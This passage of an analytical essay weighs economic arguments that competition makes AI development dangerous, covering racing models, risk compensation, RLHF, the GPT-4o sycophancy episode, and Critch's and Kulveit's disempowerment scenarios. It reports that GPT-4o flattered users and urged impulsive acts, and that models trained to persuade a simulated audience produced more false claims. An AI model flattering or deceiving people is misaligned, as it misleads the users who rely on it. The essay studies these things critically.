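| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
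| Three companies, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is extreme. Under it, companies almost stop capabilities research. They finish within six years only because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it about 2,900 times over that period. A government might more plausibly achieve a one-year delay, which would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

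Gan chose the common rule that is best for the companies, ignoring consumers and anyone else who might be hurt. If each company's value apart from the prize is 1, Gan's formulas imply an expected payoff per company of 0.48 from racing and 1.59 under the common rule. The companies would more than triple their expected payoffs by slowing down together, but they wouldn't keep to the slower pace voluntarily, because each could gain by speeding up again.

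The chance of a private lead stops companies from slowing down. Gan also considered companies that publish all their findings about capabilities immediately, so that none can get ahead. These companies slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies that release their work usually do so late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight of safety. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit speed, so the hurdle in the model stays at 8.3%. The accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, though companies would offset part of the gain by racing faster.

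### When one company slows down

If only one of the three companies adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The other two companies also slow down somewhat, from 50% research to 35%, rather than speeding up to compensate.

This counts against the strong claim, which requires that no company's restraint can lower the total risk. One company's restraint makes everyone safer here, but competition still penalizes that company in the sense that the premise requires. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38, even though it is much more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, to 1.01.

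When one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with what companies keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that a company that could convincingly commit to caution would lead its competitors to slow down, and that this could leave all of them better off.

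### The number of competitors

Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. As the number of companies grows, each has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the total danger. For these figures, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

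Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. They also found that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but can make it safer when there are few firms, because those firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

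Other models give different results for additional competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed players who compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that threatens the survival of all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the paper that found fragmentation dangerous, so the results differ because of their assumptions, not because of a dispute between schools of thought. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to their own result. Extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals.

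Competition may not speed up release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early when going first brings an advantage, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. Premise 2 therefore depends on a large reward for being first, because a company that can profit nearly as much by following can let a rival take the risk.

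### How far to trust Gan's figures

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed ways for the government to slow AI development. The group gave this figure, the 18 months, the three companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation "for the sake of example", not as estimates. It said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control.

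Gan also assumed that companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to produce that share. The finding that the contest accounts for 94% of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle follows largely from this assumption. The fitted value of *κ* isn't based on data about how customers respond to a head start, and the results are sensitive to this value. If a head start mattered half as much, companies would put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95% and the chance would be 81%.

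How much of the extra risk comes from the contest and how much from the externality depends on which is removed first. With both present, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, which removes both, it is 6%. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing only the externality, by making each company count the full danger that its own research adds, lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%. The two causes multiply each other because a company that counts only a third of the danger acts as though every reward for speed were three times as large.

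Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, which is about seven times the common-rule hurdle rather than 33 times. A common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest's average share falls to 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, companies would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize for speed. So people who think the danger is small should still expect fast development, but they have less reason to blame the contest for it.

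The model leaves out the money companies earn from customers along the way, a serious omission in an argument about profit. Including this revenue could shift the results in either direction. A company that cuts research has more computing power to sell, which makes caution cheaper. But customers want the best AI model, so a company that falls behind could lose revenue long before anyone wins the final prize. Companies in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to each other, for example by punishing a rival that speeds up or rewarding one that slows down.

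These limits cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the direction of the result. Racing companies go faster than they would if they set their pace jointly, whenever each company counts only part of the danger, a lead improves its odds, and an extra month adds enough safety. Whether the difference in speed is large enough to matter depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

### People in a race

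Economic models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race.

In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied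 by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A small amount of cheating was tempting even when the chance of a setback could reach 90%. If both players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect to earn 99 units. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 7 units.

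Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour, but it did not. Players in the group with a 10% maximum, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That group also had a different mix of nationalities, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds and tastes for risk.

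The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from the second round on. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe nearly doubled when the opponent had just played Unsafe. This may overstate the effect, because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout. When the researchers used the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

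The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. The effect of being ahead is hard to isolate partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders were inclined to take risks from the start.

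The experiment also differs from the AI race in who bears the risk. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had cut corners. If an AI catastrophe would hit every company, caution protects each of them less, because a rival can still cause the disaster. Selfish players would then have less reason to choose Safe than they had in this game, where more than half of the choices were already Unsafe. But players who know they could ruin someone else may hold back out of decency, and a shared danger gives both sides a reason to cooperate. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test either possibility.

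The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe rounds. The finding that people copy an opponent's carelessness is still useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone being unusually willing to take risks. It modestly supports the premise, but the participants were strangers playing for £2, and executives with boards, regulators and years to think may behave differently.

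## Whether safety gains are spent on speed

The third premise of the argument from incentives is risk compensation, the idea that when safety research makes a given pace of development less dangerous, companies speed up and offset part of the safety gain. The middle claim depends on this premise, and the strong claim requires that they offset all of the gain. The idea comes from road safety, where economists have tested it for half a century.

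### Drivers and seat belts

In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, as David Henderson recounts in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman tentatively suggested that better-protected drivers drove more aggressively, which would have offset the whole safety gain.

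That result has not held up well. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to be much larger. Peltzman, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, later called his own paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He stands by the theory and says the remaining argument is about the size of the response in each case.

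Pedestrian deaths are a cleaner test of whether seat belts make drivers careless, because a driver's belt cannot protect a pedestrian. If belts do have this effect, more pedestrians should die as more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested this with data from every US state between 1983 and 1997, when nearly all of them passed belt laws at different times. Belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Some earlier studies had linked belt use to more deaths. Cohen and Einav suspected that those studies had reversed cause and effect, since people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. When they counted only the changes in belt use caused by the laws, the apparent harm to people outside cars was no longer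 statistically significant.

They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives, well short of the government's estimate of 5,536. The shortfall could have a cause other than careless driving. Earlier research had found that cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and they presumably have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them.

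Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. Most of their estimates showed no effect on people outside cars. But in three of the four analyses that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose significantly after states tightened a weaker law. Compensation may therefore be small rather than absent. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most earlier tests had found some compensation, though they relied on aggregate data.

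AI companies may gain a great deal from going faster, while ordinary drivers gain little, so stock-car racing is a closer comparison. Henderson cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while the number of accidents per race went up. Drivers took more risk, which offset little of the protection. However, the restraint protected the same people who chose to drive harder. When an AI company speeds up, most of the people it endangers are like pedestrians, who don't choose how fast the driver goes.

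### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe applied risk compensation to AI companies in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the paper's model into a web app, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

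In the model, a company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. Accepting more risk lets it build a more capable system and earn more, provided no disaster follows. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with any given performance is safer than before. The invented numbers below show a breakthrough that halves the risk at every level of performance.

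| Performance | Risk of disaster before | Risk of disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 5% |
| 80 | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 20% |

A company that stays at a capability level of 60 halves its risk. If it moves to 80, it gets a better product at the same 10% risk it already accepted. Its rivals can make the same calculation, and any that stay at 60 may lose the competition. Once they have all moved to 80, the breakthrough has made AI more capable but no safer. Competition might even push them past 80.

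The companies can use the breakthrough to raise performance only if higher performance is achievable. Suppose the model's performance boundary, the highest performance anyone can reach without prohibitive cost, is 60. The companies then can't raise performance any further, and the risk falls to 5%. A large enough advance also lowers the risk when the boundary is higher. If the boundary is 80 and a technique cuts every risk to a quarter of its old value, the companies can raise performance to 80 and still have a 5% risk, half of what they started with.

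As Modeling Cooperation points out, safety research may therefore do the most good when companies care least about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. This is a problem for the argument from incentives. If companies already build the most capable systems they can, whatever the danger, they cannot respond to each safety gain by going further unless the safety work itself moves the boundary, for instance by helping researchers develop new technology. Modeling Cooperation accepts that this could happen and expects some compensation in that case, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary.

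In the model, a breakthrough can leave the world in more danger than before, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is very unlikely to apply in practice.

### One company without rivals

Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, reached a net rise in risk by a simpler route, using a single company with no competitors. Let *C* be the capability of the AI it deploys and *W* the amount of safety work that outside researchers have done. In Trammell's main example, the chance that no catastrophe follows is *e*^(−*C*/*W*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the company and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it places on a world without the new AI. It picks the *C* that maximises

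(*C* + *k*) × *e*^(−*C*/*W*)

The answer is *C* = *W* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *W* is smaller than *k*.

If *k* is zero, the company considers a world without the AI as bad as a catastrophe. It then raises capability in exact proportion to safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much work researchers do. If *k* is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work at first lowers the chance of survival, because it leads a company that would have deployed nothing to deploy something dangerous. In the next table, *k* is 1 and capability is capped at 3.

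| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Trammell uses aeroplanes as a real-world example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and hardly anyone would die in a crash. Early safety improvements led to more accidents by making flight worth the risk. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because there was little more to gain from flying recklessly.

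More-than-complete compensation therefore requires a company to be holding back substantially because of the danger. One commenter objected that AI companies are not doing this and may never do it, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell replied that there is currently not much restraint, but thought this had a good chance of changing once systems offer enormous benefits at enormous risk. The strong claim requires more than restraint, because enough safety work eventually lowers the risk as long as capability has some upper limit at any given time, as in the last two rows of the table.

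In both models, companies weigh danger against reward again after every advance, but a company might decide differently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that grants its safety-minded employees' requests up to a fixed total sacrifice. When a safety technique requires less sacrifice, these employees can ask for more of it. The company sacrifices as much as before, and all of the gain goes into safety.

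Suppose a company releases any model whose estimated risk is below a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling was delaying its releases, each better safeguard lets it release a more capable model under the same ceiling, which uses up the entire safety gain. Wilde, whose theory Cohen and Einav mention as an extreme version of Peltzman's, thought that drivers behave this way, adjusting how they drive to keep their risk of death at a fixed target. A ceiling does limit the risk, unlike a fixed safety budget. But under a ceiling, more safety research leads to earlier releases until the company reaches another limit.

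### How much racing companies give back

Gan's model of three racing companies gives a rough estimate of the effect. When Gan raised each company's safety research from the baseline of 5% of its computing power to 25%, the companies responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%. Gan's formulas imply that it would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. The faster race therefore cancelled about 8 points of a possible 29-point reduction, or roughly a quarter. This estimate may be too high, because companies that use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capabilities have none left to serve customers, and a real company that needed revenue would probably increase capability research by less.

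Gan also tried making safety research more productive while leaving the companies' spending on it at 5%.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the old pace | Chance after companies speed up | Share of the gain used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the baseline | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 29% |

When the companies know more about safety, another month of delay removes less danger. They speed up because that smaller reduction no longer justifies falling behind in the race.

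On these figures, companies use up about a quarter to a third of each safety gain by moving faster and keep the rest, so the middle claim is true and the strong claim is false. The weak claim is also true, because a 54% chance of catastrophe is intolerable, but compensation is not the main reason, since the chance would still have been 46% without it. Most of the remaining danger comes from the pace the companies had chosen before safety improved.

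One of Gan's results contradicts the premise, because companies slow down when safety research becomes more productive. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, racing companies put 95% of their computing power into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 89%. At baseline productivity, they put 50% into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 75%. It would have fallen only to 81% if they had kept their pace, so slowing down nearly doubles the benefit. More productive safety research can be worth waiting for. This case is less secure than the others because Gan's general results assume that a month's delay is worth more the faster companies are going, and that assumption fails when productivity is this low.

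Compensation doesn't require competition either. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive under the common rule, the companies also sped up a little. Their research share rose from 0.06% to 0.22%, while the chance of catastrophe fell from 5.8% to 4.9%. Speeding up can be a sensible use of part of a safety gain. When Peltzman first presented his results, Henderson argued that a driver who can go faster saves time, which is a benefit even if it doesn't show up in the death figures. In AI, though, other people bear much of the extra danger.

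Gan fixed the amount each company spends on safety, so Gan's model cannot show companies cutting their own safety work when someone else does more. Trammell calls this crowding out and treats it separately from risk compensation. Crowding out would increase the losses, as it did between the provider and its clients in Tsoy's model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Critics who say safety research has sped up AI development most often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as groundwork for harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI whose actions people struggle to evaluate. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 doubted that training on expensive human judgements was practical,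 so they took little interest in what would go wrong with it later. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not yet important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his own contribution to RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also doubted that keeping AI less useful would improve safety much, because he thought people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly, and he expected most of the effective safety research to happen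 when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous.

One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that had attracted far less attention. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was easy for the public to use. He had seen direct comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor trained without it, which suggested a real but modest difference.

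Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano readily accepted this and guessed that such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by a week or two. He also guessed that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic still thought the money had done three to five times as much to speed up AGI as typical AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than that.

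Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, later provided some new evidence for the critic's view. Sydney was so aggressive towards users that the critic considered it "economically unviable". An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations instead of using RLHF. If that guess was right, imitating examples was a poor substitute for RLHF, and RLHF mattered more to the business than Christiano had suggested.

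Another objection was that developing RLHF for the sake of safety had achieved nothing if companies would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot. That seems right, but it is equally true of the commercial effects. His defence therefore depends on whether the early safety benefits outweighed the harm from a few days or weeks of acceleration, and the inevitability of RLHF does not help to show that they did.

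Even if the critics are right, RLHF made the product better and brought in more money, unlike a seat belt. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) allow for this in their model of competing developers. The performance a developer gives up for safety can be small or even negative when customers will buy only safe systems, as they expect with self-driving cars. A company then has its own reasons to adopt the safety measure, but it can spend the extra revenue on building a more capable model, which can undo some of the safety gain even if nobody at the company decides to take a bigger risk.

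Risk compensation in the strict sense would mean that a company released a more capable model because RLHF had made it reliable enough. Trammell suggested that this may have happened at some AI companies, but did not claim to know how large the effect was and knew of no attempt to measure it. Measuring it would be difficult because companies take time to respond. If the pace of releases has not changed a month after a safety technique is published, researchers still know very little about what companies will eventually do with it. The dispute over RLHF also lacks a necessary measurement. Even if both sides agreed on how many weeks RLHF had accelerated AI development, they would have to weigh that against the danger it removed, which neither Christiano nor his main critic quantified.

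## Harm from AI that does what its buyers want

The fourth premise of the argument from incentives is that serious harm would remain even if every AI system did exactly what the people paying for it wanted, because people sometimes pay for things that hurt themselves or others. If this premise is true, it is enough to make the weak claim true. The evidence about individual products is concrete, but it mostly concerns faults that better testing could catch. Two well-known arguments about whole economies describe harm that can occur without faulty products, but nobody has been able to test them.

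### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

When OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, it scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that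 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the user trial over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

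Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a more commercial account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, four of whom said that users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the update despite a specific warning, not just vague unease.

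The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman said publicly, but going back to an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of the cases have led to lawsuits. The cases can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

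In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 flattered people less, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. This looks like risk compensation, since OpenAI used better safeguards as a reason to bring back some of what had made the product risky.

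Competition kept up the pressure to please users. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" that December and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) described a shift in emphasis from gaining users to short-term revenue. This shift could help or hurt, because a company that depends on subscriptions has less reason to prolong conversations than one that sells advertising, but it still needs customers to enjoy them.

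OpenAI has also refused some users what they wanted. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o altogether, despite protests from people who preferred its personality. This probably cost OpenAI little money, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026).

The episode gives the premise only partial support. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, so the model was faulty by the company's standards. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and ordinary mitigation such as a similar test might have stopped the release. But a test can only measure how agreeable a chatbot is, and someone still has to decide how agreeable it should be. A company that judges its product by how often people return has a reason to make the chatbot more agreeable than is good for some of them. The choice affects many conversations.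 Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarised a Times report that nearly half of the requests for life advice concern relationships and other personal problems, and that OpenAI's researchers warn that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to please an audience makes it less honest. They had two small, freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies.

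For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages and the audience chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience members had thought of each message. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the original descriptions for false or misleading content.

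The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests.

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
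| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The models also became more populist in the election setting and slightly more likely to encourage harmful behaviour on social media.

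Some of these changes are tiny. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's summary is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same number before and after training. The summary presents the 14% alongside a 6.3% rise in sales, but the sales figure comes from a Llama model trained by the other method. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where the number of posts with false information rose from about 17 to 49.

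The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but false claims in the election setting didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

To test whether the gains carried over to real people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to people, but the test doesn't show that deception was the reason. The participants also never received the products. A real customer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review.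 El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication in ways that their simulated ones could not.

The figures also suggest that an honest seller could do well. Llama won about six more contests in every hundred after training, while its misleading pitches rose by only about three in a thousand. Nearly all of its gain must have come from something other than the deception that GPT-4o caught, so a seller who discarded the misleading pitches would have kept most of it. Honesty could mean giving up more of the gain on social media, where Qwen's false posts rose by 3 points alongside a 7.5-point gain. El and Zou suggest checking for deception during training and suppressing it. On these figures, that mitigation might sacrifice little of the gain, but a seller who never hears from misled customers has little reason to adopt it.

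### Critch's production web

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, cover what they call systemic risks, which are close to structural risks. One of their scenarios is the production web, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It unfolds as follows:

1. Technology companies sell an AI assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work.
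2. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so almost every industry automates.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else.
4. These companies replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people plentiful cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can easily show in court that such cheap goods harm consumers.
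5. People eventually agree that the companies are endangering them, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story in several ways to show that the details hardly matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and grow richer, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if one company refuses to automate, its competitors take its customers.

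Critch proposed two kinds of remedy. One is to give every AI system a strong preference against harming or sidelining humanity, which is a task for alignment research. The other is to reduce the pressure to compete. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a more general explanation of how people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. People also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think this influence would weaken once the institutions no longer needed human work.

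Companies pay people because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them. As wages disappear, companies have less reason to produce what former workers would have bought. The change can begin before AI is good enough to replace everyone, because people and companies stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless.

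Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and the army. A government that treats its citizens badly enough loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the policing, a government loses much less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them.

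The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies that ruin their believers have tended to die out, because they needed living believers to spread them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such ideologies going without human believers.

In the milder outcome, people become richer but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

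### Whether people would notice and respond

The most direct objection to both scenarios is that people would have their own AI advisers. An AI that truly served a company's owners would warn them that the company was destroying what kept them alive, and would keep paying them their profits in the meantime. Critics of Critch's scenario argued that an AI that did neither would be misaligned, so the scenario describes a technical failure after all.

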